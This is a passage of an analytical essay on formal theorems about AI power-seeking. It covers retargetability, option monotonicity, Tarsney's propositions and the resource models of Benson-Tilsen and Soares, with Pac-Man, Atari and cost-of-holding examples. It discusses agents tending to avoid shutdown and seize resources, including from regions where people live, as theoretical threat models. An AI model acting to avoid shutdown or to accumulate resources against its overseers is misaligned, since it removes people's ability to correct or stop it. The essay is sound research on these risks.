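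The theorem doesn't require B to be larger than A either. If we reverse the rule so that Pac-Man lives only if the number is 1, the same argument shows that at least five times as many settings favour death, although there is one way to die and there are two ways to live. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" rule that picks death whatever its parameter is, and would still do so if more fruit were added. We therefore need a further argument to draw any conclusion about larger option sets from Theorem 3.6.

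### What the copies do

Appendix A of the paper gives that argument for agents that choose among *outcome lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome. Under Definition A.7, B contains n copies of A if there are n involutions that each map A to a subset of B and leave the other copies unchanged. The set {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {death}, because death can be swapped with either fruit without affecting the other.

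Theorem A.13 covers every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries and on how many there are. Let C be the set of lotteries the agent can choose. If B contains n copies of A, and the relabellings leave C as a whole unchanged, then in every orbit at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A.

The proof has the same two steps as the one for optimal policies, with probabilities in place of values. For a utility function u and one of the relabellings φ,

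p(A | u) = p(φA | φu) ≤ p(B | φu).

The equality holds because the agent faces the same expected utilities under different labels. The inequality holds because φA is part of B, and an agent is at least as likely to choose from a set as from one part of it. If Pac-Man has a 30% chance of taking the cherry, he has at least a 30% chance of taking a fruit.

Theorem A.13 therefore still uses set inclusion, but differently from option monotonicity, which compares an agent that has few options with the same agent when it has more. In Theorem A.13, the agent always has the options in C, and only the set of outcomes we count grows. A cost can't break this inequality, because taking the cherry is a way of taking a fruit whatever the fruit costs. It can still break the equality if it makes the agent treat the relabelled outcomes differently.

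Applying this inequality twice, as in the proof for optimal policies, shows that if u favours A, then φu favours B, which is the first condition of n-fold retargetability.

The third condition holds because each relabelling doesn't change the other copies. Suppose u and v both favour death, and swapping death and the cherry in u gives the same result, w, as swapping death and the apple in v. Then the apple is as likely under w as death is under v. The first swap doesn't involve the apple, so the apple is also as likely under w as under u, where it is less likely than death. Death is therefore less likely under v than under u. The same reasoning about the cherry shows that death is less likely under u than under v, a contradiction. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule for which this reasoning fails, and its six parameters split three to three instead of four to two.

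The power-seeking theorems require the larger set of options to contain copies of the smaller set, so having more options is not enough. Suppose that Pac-Man can get fruit only through two lotteries, one with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. He still has two ways to live and one way to die, but neither lottery is a copy of certain death. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, dying is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the cherry, the apple and death. For example, when death is worth 9 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, the better lottery is worth only 6. Tarsney objects that the theorems make "substantial assumptions about the decision situations the agent faces", and the requirement for copies is one of them.

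The requirement that C stay unchanged is also stricter than the matching requirement for optimal agents, which applies only to the options left after the proof sets the extra ones aside. In the two-room environment with the right-hand room closed, the earlier theorems apply to a comparison between shutdown and everything the agent can do in the left-hand room, but Theorem A.13 doesn't, because swapping shutdown with *p1* would change the option of alternating between *p1* and *p2*.

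Turner and Tadepalli also prove that, for optimal agents, the tendency is stronger when more exchanges work, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. In the environment with shutdown and two rooms, an agent can also settle in *p1*, *q1* or *q2*. If it maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the goals in every orbit, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They strengthen one of the lemmas behind the POWER results in the same way, and that proof does use option monotonicity. POWER is an average of optimal values, so a claim that one state has more of it must involve the values of options.

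### Which choice rules qualify

Proposition A.11 lists seven rules that have the tendency whenever B contains n copies of A and the relabellings leave C unchanged. The counts below are for the six arrangements of Pac-Man's utilities.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Favour survival | Favour neither | Favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Takes the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Random choice among the best | Picks at random if several outcomes tie for best | 4 | 0 | 2 |
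| Anti-rational choice | Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann rationality | Picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), here with T = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Best of k | Draws k outcomes at random and takes the best of them, here with k = 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing | Picks at random among outcomes worth at least t, here with t = 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizing | Picks at random from the top fraction q of outcomes, here with q = 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

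The satisficer shows how weak "most" can be. When death is worth 5 or 10, exactly one of the fruits is also good enough, so Pac-Man is equally likely to live or die. When death is worth 0, he always lives. The theorem requires at least twice as many arrangements to favour living as favour death. It holds here because two favour living and none favour death.

The proof for quantilizing assumes that the agent starts from a uniform distribution over its options. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any starting distribution in which every member of B is at least as probable as every member of A. If the starting distribution strongly favours death, the result isn't guaranteed, because the agent is no longer indifferent to the labels, and the stubborn rule is the extreme case of this.

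### An agent that picks the worst outcome

The anti-rational agent is the clearest evidence that the tendency doesn't depend on options being valuable. Suppose Pac-Man can at first only die, then can also reach the cherry, and then the apple as well. The table below averages over the six arrangements of utilities for three agents: one that picks the best outcome, one that picks at random, and one that picks the worst.

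| Available outcomes | Chance of surviving, for all three agents | Average utility, best | Average utility, random | Average utility, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Death, cherry | 1/2 | 8.3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Death, cherry, apple | 2/3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Each new fruit makes the anti-rational agent worse off, yet it ends up with a fruit just as often as the agent that picks the best outcome.

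Turner and Tadepalli point out that minimising u is the same as maximising −u, so every new fruit helps the anti-rational agent if we measure its success by −u. This argument doesn't apply to the random agent, which has no preferences. It gains nothing from the fruit and still survives two thirds of the time.

"Power-seeking" is a misleading name for what these agents do. Turner and Tadepalli keep the earlier definition, in which a policy seeks power if it leads to states whose optimal value, averaged over many goals, is high. The anti-rational agent meets this definition when it goes right, even though it will make the worst possible use of the options there. So an agent's tendency to end up with more options is not evidence that it wants or benefits from them.

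Costs therefore affect the count only if they change what the agent chooses. If the agent's rule ignores a cost, the count stays the same no matter how much the agent loses.

### The parameters that are allowed

The second condition of n-fold retargetability holds automatically when every utility function is allowed. It fails when the swapped utility function is not one the agent could have. For instance, if every allowed utility function assigns the 10 to death, only the first two rows of Pac-Man's table remain, and he dies in both.

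Milder restrictions can also block the theorem. Suppose no allowed goal gives death a utility of 0. Four rows remain, two in which Pac-Man dies and two in which he lives. Swapping death and the cherry works for the first row in which he dies but turns the second into a forbidden row, while swapping death and the apple works only for the second. No single permutation works for both, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the two outcomes are equally common.

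A fixed cost of surviving is a restriction of this kind. Every allowed utility function has the same amount deducted from both fruits and nothing deducted from death. Swapping death and the cherry moves one of the deductions to death, so the result is no longer allowed. The modeller could instead build the cost into the choice rule and leave the utilities alone. Every arrangement would then be allowed, but Theorem A.13 would no longer cover the rule, because it would treat death differently from fruit. The modeller would have to check directly whether each swap still changes the agent's choice, as the first condition requires.

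A goal that stays the same under every permutation, such as one where all rewards are zero, causes a different problem. An agent that favours A when it gets no reward signal will favour A throughout that goal's orbit, so Turner and Tadepalli have to exclude this case when they discuss agents that learn.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their results to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They first consider an agent whose reward depends only on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room than if it stays, so an agent that maximises this reward tends to leave.

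But this assumes that designers could assign any reward to any screen. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that most such reward functions would look like random noise to a person, so they also consider a reward that adds up a fixed weight for each item the agent is carrying. The first room contains only a key, and the agent can get a sword, a torch or an amulet elsewhere. Each of these three items can take the key's place in the argument, so at least three times as many item weightings favour leaving as favour staying.

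For agents that learn by trial and error, the argument is less formal. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never reaches the first key, so it never receives a reward for any item. Changing the rewards can't change what it learns, so it is not retargetable. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find the sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The learning algorithm they prove retargetable is much simpler. It tries five actions over 100 trials and learns which has the highest reward.

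In the same game, the result also depends on what the parameter describes. Suppose the agent will die unless its first move is down. If its parameter assigns a reward to each of the five first moves, at least four times as many parameters favour the four fatal moves as favour going down. If its parameter assigns rewards to final outcomes instead, most parameters favour going down, because the agent can then reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargetability less worrying, but also less useful to people who want the agent to accomplish something.

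Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the earlier theorems to apply to the ones that build on them. His point about dividing the world into states certainly does. If we count being caught by each of three ghosts as a separate outcome, there are three ways to die and two to live, so the theorem implies a tendency towards death.

Turner came to doubt that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals, and later thought the theorems were informative about the utility functions an agent uses in its own planning, not about the optimal policies for a reward function. If so, the condition on allowed parameters is harder to check. Designers can easily swap two values in a reward function, but the condition would depend on whether training could produce an agent with the correspondingly swapped goal.

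## Finding it in decision trees and models of resources

The agents in Tarsney and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares again always take their best option. Tarsney's agent plans through a decision tree, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares' agent spends resources across a universe. The proofs in both papers are short, so the step that uses option monotonicity is easy to find. It is harder to tell whether the larger option set contains the smaller one, because that depends on assumptions about the world.

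### Lotteries and random agents

A *strategy* specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might face in the tree. Following a strategy from a given position leads to a lottery over final outcomes. These lotteries are the options, and a position's option set contains the lotteries of all the strategies available from it. Since the agent can also choose between strategies at random, the set includes every mixture of its members. If there are three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners represent getting one outcome for certain. An option set is then a point, a line segment or a straight-sided region with no dents.

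A *random agent* maximises expected utility for a goal drawn from one of the distributions Tarsney allows, and picks at random between equally good positions. A ranking of positions by power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every such distribution.

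### Four meanings of more power

Tarsney says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves a proposition about each. In the table, A and B are the option sets of two positions.

| Proposition | B gives more power than A if | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is part of B, and B contains other lotteries too | Strict |
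| 2 | A is in the interior of B | Absolute |
| 3 | A relabelled copy of A is part of B, and B contains other lotteries too | Weak |
| 4 | A relabelled copy of A is in the interior of B | Strict |

The proof of Proposition 1 starts from option monotonicity, which ensures that B is no worse than A under any goal. To show that B is better under some goals, Tarsney takes a lottery that is in B but not in A. Because A is convex, a straight line can separate it from that lottery, and this line gives a utility function that ranks the lottery above everything in A. The lottery still ranks highest after small changes to the utilities, so a random agent has some probability of strictly preferring B, and it never strictly prefers A.

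For example, suppose A guarantees outcome *o1*, while B lets the agent choose between *o1* and *o2*. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, B is better half the time. The other half of the time, *o1* is the best option in both sets, so the agent tosses a coin. It therefore chooses B with probability 3/4, but the probability that B is better for it is only 1/2.

Proposition 2 removes these ties when A is in the *interior* of B, meaning that the agent can take any lottery in A, move a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in B. Under option monotonicity, the best lottery in A is also available in B, and the agent can improve on it by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Suppose A contains only the lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and B lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability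 between outcomes. If the outcomes have utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the lottery in A is worth about 0.533, and moving 0.1 from the worst outcome to the best adds 0.07.

In general, the gain is 0.1 times the difference between the highest and lowest utilities, so it is positive unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, which has probability zero. Plain inclusion doesn't guarantee a positive gain because A may touch the edge of B. In the earlier example, *o1* is a corner of the triangle, and an agent that likes *o1* best has no better lottery to move to. The gain under Proposition 2 can still be tiny, such as 0.001 when the utilities are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51.

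The proof of Proposition 3 combines symmetry and inclusion, as Turner and colleagues' proofs do. Tarsney argues that a random agent is as likely to prefer A to its relabelled copy as the other way round, because the agent's utility function comes from a distribution that treats outcomes alike. Option monotonicity then implies that adding the rest of B to the copy can't lower the value of the best lottery.

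However, the symmetry argument needs a restriction that the paper omits. It works if relabelling only swaps pairs of outcomes, as Turner and colleagues require, but Tarsney allows any permutation. Suppose one lottery gives *o1*, *o2* and *o3* probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. Cycling the labels turns one lottery into the other, so they count as equally powerful. But an agent that wants just one outcome, and is equally likely to want any of the three, prefers the first lottery when it wants *o1* and the second when it wants *o2* or *o3*. A distribution can consist almost entirely of such goals and still meet all of Tarsney's conditions. Propositions 3 and 4 are therefore false as stated, but they hold if relabelling is limited to swapping pairs.

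Even then, the extra lotteries in B may not make the agent more likely to choose B. In Tarsney's example, going up gives *o1*, *o2* and *o3* probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between a copy of this lottery, with the first two probabilities swapped, and a lottery with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The additional lottery helps only an agent that prefers *o2* to *o1*, and such an agent would go down for the copy anyway. With utilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, going up is worth about 0.48, the copy 0.60 and the additional lottery about 0.72, so the agent gains from the extra option without changing its choice to go down. An agent that prefers *o1* goes up, so both directions are equally likely.

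Proposition 4 rules out this case by putting the copy in the interior of B. Suppose going down instead lets the agent start from the copy and move up to 0.05 of probability between any two outcomes. If the agent's utilities for *o1*, *o2* and *o3* are 0.5, 0.4 and 1, going up has an expected utility of 0.55 and the copy has about 0.533. Moving 0.05 from *o2* to *o3* adds 0.03, so the agent goes down even though it prefers *o1* to *o2*. Agents like this one make going down the more common choice. Others prefer *o1* to *o2* so strongly that they still go up, which is why the convergence isn't absolute.

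### Why no complete ranking works

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these four relations. No other definition of power could rank them all, because Proposition 5 shows that a ranking of every pair of positions can't be even weakly convergent, given how little Tarsney assumes about the agent's goals.

The proof compares two positions, each with three possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, has an expected utility of 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. A random agent will almost certainly choose the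 first position if nearly all possible goals are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please, so any ranking of the two positions is wrong for one of these distributions.

Tarsney considers measuring power by the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. This measure is about 0.69 for being able to rule out an outcome and 0.65 for being able to raise an outcome's probability, but agents that are hard to please choose raising a probability. Option monotonicity can't settle the comparison because neither set of options contains the other or a copy of it. With independent uniform utilities, the agent chooses to rule out an outcome two times in three, but that figure depends on the distribution of utilities.

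The gaps matter less for an agent that could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its option set would contain every other option set, and coming close to absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney doubts that absolute power is attainable in practice, and adds that an agent might not seek even near-absolute power if the costs were very high or its prospects were already good.

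### Whether a survivor can match the result of its death

Tarsney assumes that an agent that survives but does nothing would leave the world just as it would be if the agent had died. Under that assumption, Proposition 1 applies to survival. Proposition 2 also applies, unless the lottery that follows death is on the edge of the surviving agent's option set.

The propositions require only that a surviving agent can reproduce the lottery its death would produce, even if it has to act to do so. Suppose the agent's death would give each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. If it survives and does nothing, people react to its presence, and the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that can move up to 0.1 of probability between outcomes can restore the original lottery with some room to spare, so survival is still better for every goal that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes.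 An agent that can move only 0.05 can't restore it. If its utilities are 1, 1 and 0, death is worth about 0.667 and survival at most 0.65. The assumption is therefore safer for agents with more influence over the outcomes.

This example treats an outcome as the same whether the agent lives or dies. Gallow calls a decision *small world* if at least two available acts could lead to the same result, and *grand world* if results are described in enough detail that this never happens. He argues that real agents face grand world decisions because they may care how a result comes about. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike spending time on anything else.

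If living and dying always lead to different outcomes, the survivor's option set can't contain the lottery that follows death, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. The only remaining approach is to match the outcomes by relabelling them. Proposition 3 can still apply, but Proposition 4 can apply only if "interior" is defined without counting outcomes that the larger set can't reach, as one of Tarsney's own examples requires.

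Gallow still finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. In his example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. The agent compares today's prize with the best of the others. If there are five prizes and their utilities are independent and uniform, today's prize is the best with probability 1/5, so the agent waits with probability 4/5.

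But the option that leaves an agent more choices isn't always the one most likely to keep it alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives roulette, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette. If the agent commits to a whole plan at the start and its desires are random, it is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

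### Information that can be ignored

An agent can ignore what it learns, just as it can choose to do nothing. *Good's theorem* states that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, though Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The agent can bet $1 to win $1, and it can listen to a free forecast before deciding. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to predict a win or a loss. The horse wins with probability 0.7 after a forecast of a win and 0.1 after a forecast of a loss, so its overall chance of winning is 0.4.

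| Plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Bet whatever the forecast | −$0.20 |
| Don't bet whatever the forecast | $0 |
| Bet only if the forecast is a win | $0.20 |
| Bet only if the forecast is a loss | −$0.40 |

Without the forecast, the agent has only the first two plans. Both are still available after it listens, so the best of the four plans can't be worse than the best of those two. Ahmed and Salow call this inequality the Principle of Maximization, which is the same as option monotonicity. Tarsney makes the same argument with trees. Learning adds a chance event before the original choice of actions, and an agent that takes the same action whatever it learns faces the same lottery as if it had learned nothing.

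One condition is that gathering the information does not use up any of the old options. Skyrms' example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so he can't use it when he needs it.

The agent must also be able to rely on itself to use the information well. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a hand that can point in 60 directions. The agent can bet that the hand is at an odd number or an even number, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the agent expects to lose 10 cents on either bet, so it doesn't bet. A glance tells it the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It would make a losing bet wherever the hand was, so it is better off not looking.

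The agent would lose nothing by looking without betting, but it knows it won't stick to that plan. The example assumes that the agent can't tell exactly which positions its glance has left open, because otherwise it could work out that the hand must be in the middle. Ahmed and Salow accept that this assumption is disputed, but argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on a disputed point. Their other counterexample involves agents that don't maximise expected utility, and Tarsney excludes such agents.

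Good's theorem can also fail in games with other players. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem's guarantee requires that the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the possible states of the world.

### When taking resources pays for itself

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into *regions*, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates some of its resources to the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are possible there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones. A strategy is *feasible* if the agent has the resources for every action when it needs them. The agent picks the feasible strategy that maximizes the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

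An agent with extra resources can still follow any strategy that was feasible without them, because whatever it leaves unallocated carries over. Leftover resources can't lower its utility, because only the states of the regions count. Together, these two rules amount to free disposal. In the model, resources need no storage or maintenance, and no one objects if the agent hoards them. Delay doesn't lower utility either, because utility depends only on the final outcome.

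The theorems concern a region the agent is *indifferent* to, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a way of getting new resources from that region through actions that each return at least the resources the agent put in. It is a *free lunch* if the agent doesn't have to put anything in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe cheap lunches as actions that eventually return the resources they use, like making solar panels that later produce as much energy as it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires each action to return what it uses, and making a panel uses energy before the panel produces any.

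Under Theorem 1, if a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy can spare, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. This means only that the agent loses nothing by taking them. For Theorem 2, let u be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources. If a cheap lunch in the region provides what the agent needs for a strategy worth more than u, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The proof must show that an agent that takes nothing from the region can't get more than u. This uses free disposal again, because such an agent could have left unallocated any resources it gave the region and done just as well elsewhere.

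Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the region. The gain elsewhere must then exceed the most that the region's state could change the agent's utility.

A small version of the paper's "Bit Universe" shows how the conditions work. Each region contains two bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It starts with no energy. Region 1 contains two 0s, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for each bit there that ends as a 1. Region 2 contains two 1s, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

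If the agent leaves Region 2 alone, the best it can do is burn one bit in Region 1 and use the energy to change the other, for a utility of 1. If it burns both bits in Region 2, it can change both bits in Region 1, for a utility of 2. Theorem 2 applies because 2 is more than 1.

Now suppose the agent also gets a utility of w for each 1 that remains in Region 2. Leaving the region alone is worth 1 + 2w, and burning both its bits is still worth 2. The agent therefore burns the bits if w is below 0.5 and leaves them alone if w is above 0.5. At w = 0.5, the 2w it would lose in Region 2 equals the 1 it would gain in Region 1, as Theorem 3 implies.

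If Region 1 contains two 1s from the start, the agent has no use for more energy. It gets a utility of 2 whether it burns the bits in Region 2 or leaves them alone, but burning them leaves it with two spare units of energy instead of none. If keeping spare energy reduced utility at all, the agent would have a reason to leave Region 2 alone, but the model includes no such penalty.

The same is true if the agent can get all the energy it needs from a third region that it is also indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that more energy elsewhere wouldn't be enough to make a powerful agent spare the region where people live. The cost of stripping that region would have to exceed the value of its resources, which they consider implausible. Their argument works for an agent that always has a use for more energy, but even a very small cost would lead an agent with no further use for energy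 to spare the region.

### Gallow's objection and Tarsney's reply

Gallow points out that cost-free power is useful by definition, just as cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but not tautologies. He considers them informative because they cover survival, information and resources, which people had proposed as separate goals, and because they imply that an agent may accept some cost or risk to reach a more powerful position. Under Proposition 2, the agent almost certainly will do so if the cost is small enough.

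The candles are a good test of the first reason. Suppose they let an agent move up to 0.1 of probability from either of two other outcomes to a candlelit party. Its option set grows, so Proposition 1 applies to candles as it does to survival. With independent uniform utilities, the agent gains unless the party is its worst outcome, so it gains with probability 2/3. If it tosses a coin when it has nothing to gain, it takes the candles with probability 5/6. Proposition 1 therefore can't explain why people worry about machines that seek resources but not about machines that seek candles.

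Proposition 2 can, because candles help with only one outcome. Something that let the agent move probability towards any outcome would be useful for every goal. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are like this, but admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

Gallow's objection therefore doesn't succeed against Tarsney's definitions, which don't mention costs. But it has some force against his examples, which assume that survival needs no upkeep, that information is free, and that resources do no harm if the agent leaves them alone. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely, if ever, meet the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2 exactly, because almost every choice rules out some possibilities. He compares the propositions to Good's theorem, which is still informative even though information is almost never free.

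How well this defence works depends on how a small cost affects each result. Under Proposition 2, a very small cost changes the choices of only those agents that had very little to gain. Under Proposition 1, it also settles every tie in favour of the smaller set. In the example with *o1* and *o2*, even the smallest cost for having both options lowers the agent's chance of choosing the larger set from 3/4 to just under 1/2.

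## Adding a cost for holding options

A fee on *b2* alone never reversed the larger side's advantage on the fork, because *b1* stayed free. A holding cost leaves no free option to fall back on. Suppose a set Y contains every option in X and some new ones, and having Y costs h under every goal. Each old option is still available, but it is worth h less than before. Option monotonicity then guarantees only that

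best value in Y after the cost ≥ best value in X − h.

The larger set can therefore be worse, but by at most h. It is better only for goals under which the best new option beats the best old one by more than h.

### Pac-Man with a cost of living

In the Pac-Man example, death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Suppose that staying alive lowers Pac-Man's utility by a fixed amount whichever fruit he gets, perhaps because dodging ghosts takes effort.

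| Utility of death | Utility of the better fruit | Arrangements | With a cost of 4 | With a cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Dies (10 against 1) | Dies (10 against −1) |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | Lives (6 against 5) | Dies (5 against 4) |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | Lives (6 against 0) | Lives (4 against 0) |

Pac-Man lives in four of the six cases when living has a cost of 4, as he did when it had no cost, but in only two when the cost is 6.

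The swapping argument explains why the change is so abrupt. Before the cost h is added, each goal favours death or fruit by some margin. Swapping labels turns a goal that favours death into one that favours fruit by at least as much, so at least as many goals favour fruit by more than h as favour death by more than h. But once the cost is added, every goal with a margin smaller than h favours death. Two of Pac-Man's goals favour death by 5, two favour fruit by 5, and two favour fruit by 10. A cost of 4 is smaller than every margin, so it doesn't change which side any goal favours. A cost of 6 is larger than the margins of four goals, so all four favour death.

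Living can be better for Pac-Man in most arrangements and still be worse on average. With a cost of 4, living is better than death by 6 in two of the six arrangements and by 1 in another two, but worse by 9 in the remaining two. Averaged over all six, the better fruit is worth about 8.3, so living is worth about 4.3 after the cost, while death is worth 5.

### The break-even cost on the fork

Tarsney leaves to future research how likely a random agent is to choose power when its utilities are independent and uniform. The calculation is short for the fork. Let the right-hand side lead to n outcomes and have a holding cost of c, while *a* has no cost.

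Write m for the utility of the best outcome on the right. The agent goes right if the utility of *a* is below m − c. Because that utility is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability is m − c itself when m − c is positive, and 0 otherwise. The average of m is n/(n+1), so the average of m − c is n/(n+1) − c. This average includes some negative numbers, from goals for which m is less than c, and they should have counted as 0. To correct for them, we add back the average shortfall. The probability that m is below a level x is xⁿ, so the average shortfall is the integral of xⁿ from 0 to c. The right-hand side therefore wins with probability

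n/(n+1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n+1).

With two outcomes on the right, going right is better for a fraction 2/3 − c + c³/3 of all goals, which falls to 1/2 when c is about 0.168. The average value of going right is 2/3 − c, which falls to the average value of *a* when c is 1/6, or about 0.167. Between those two costs, going right is better for slightly more than half of all goals but slightly worse on average.

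| Outcomes on the right | Share of goals for going right at no cost | Cost at which the majority is lost | Cost at which the advantage in mean value is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

Adding outcomes on the right raises the break-even cost, but never above 1/2. With a very large number of outcomes, the best one is almost certainly worth close to 1, or close to 1 − c after the cost. The utility of *a* is below 1 − c with probability 1 − c, so about that share of goals favours the right. At a cost of 0.6, most goals favour the left even if the right has a million outcomes. Without a cost, the share favouring the right would approach 1 as the number of outcomes grew.

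The break-even cost also depends heavily on how utilities are distributed. Suppose the agent values one of the three outcomes at 1 and the other two at 0. The outcome it wants is on the right two times in three, so it goes right that often at any cost below 1. Now suppose the agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Then *a* is one of the good outcomes two times in three, so even a tiny cost makes the agent go left that often. In both cases, each outcome is equally likely to be the one valued differently from the other two, so that assumption alone leaves the break-even cost almost entirely undetermined.

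Above the break-even cost, the agent goes right less than half the time, but the probability can still be substantial. At a cost of 0.3, nearly twice the break-even cost, it is 0.38. Tarsney remarks that if the choice is whether the first superintelligent agent seeks power, a 50/50 chance "would be more than enough to worry about".

### Upkeep on each option

A storeroom costs the same whether it is full or empty, but some options each need their own upkeep, so the total cost grows with the number held. If upkeep costs k per option, holding n options costs kn, and the right-hand side is worth n/(n+1) − kn on average.

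Going from n options to n + 1 raises the expected best utility by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). If upkeep is 0.01 per option, the best number to hold is nine, because the ninth option adds 1/90, which is more than its upkeep, while the tenth adds only 1/110. Nine options are worth 0.90 before upkeep and 0.81 after it. Holding eight or ten is nearly as good, at about 0.809 after upkeep, but an agent forced to hold 48 would do slightly worse on average than one that had only *a*. If it could drop options for free, it would keep nine.

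The best number of options to hold is close to 1/√k − 1, where k is the upkeep per option. Cutting upkeep by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore raises that number only elevenfold, from 9 to 99.

These figures are for an agent that has to decide how many options to hold before its goal is settled. An agent that already knows its utilities would keep only its favourite outcome, at a cost of 0.01. It would hold all nine only if they came as a bundle, or if it expected its wants or circumstances to change. The theorems usually assume that the agent knows its own goal and only the observer doesn't, so the other options the observer sees may be worth nothing to the agent.

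### Why the costs refute no theorem

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least twice as many arrangements of utilities favour living as favour death. The results for Pac-Man are consistent with this because the theorem counts arrangements of the utilities that remain after any costs.

Suppose a goal assigns 5 to death, 10 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Subtracting a cost of 6 for living changes these values to 5, 4 and −6. Four of the six ways to rearrange them put the 5 on a fruit, so living is again optimal in a majority of cases. But one of those four assigns 4 to death and 5 to the cherry. The 4 is the original 10 minus the cost of living, so this rearranged goal applies that cost when Pac-Man dies and not when he lives and gets the cherry.

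Only two of the six rearrangements keep the cost on both fruits and off death, and Pac-Man dies in both. At a cost of 6, Pac-Man's six original goals fall into three orbits, two in each. Of the 18 goals in these orbits, 12 favour living, as the theorem requires. But only two of the six original goals, which have the cost on both fruits and not on death, favour living.

If the cost is tied to being alive, Pac-Man can't have a goal that assigns that cost to death instead. The class of goals he can have is then not closed under the swaps that the proof needs, so the theorem doesn't apply to that class.

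A fixed cost restricts the class only if utilities before the cost have a limited range. If they could be any numbers, the goal that assigns 4 to death, 5 to the cherry and −6 to the apple would be allowed, because subtracting a cost of 6 for living from utilities of 4, 11 and 0 gives those values. The class would be closed and the theorem would apply again. This helps the theorem less than it seems to, because a cost of 6 is large when utilities run from 0 to 10 and negligible when they run into the thousands. Anyone who thinks the cost of survival is large is already assuming something about the range of utilities.

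Tarsney makes the corresponding assumption with probabilities. His distributions treat all outcomes alike, so every outcome has the same average utility. If most goals shared a cost of staying alive, the outcomes that require survival would have a lower average utility than death, which his distributions rule out. Someone who treats all outcomes alike to avoid making assumptions about an agent's goals is therefore still assuming that any cost of having power averages out to zero.

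### Aversion to power and attraction to it

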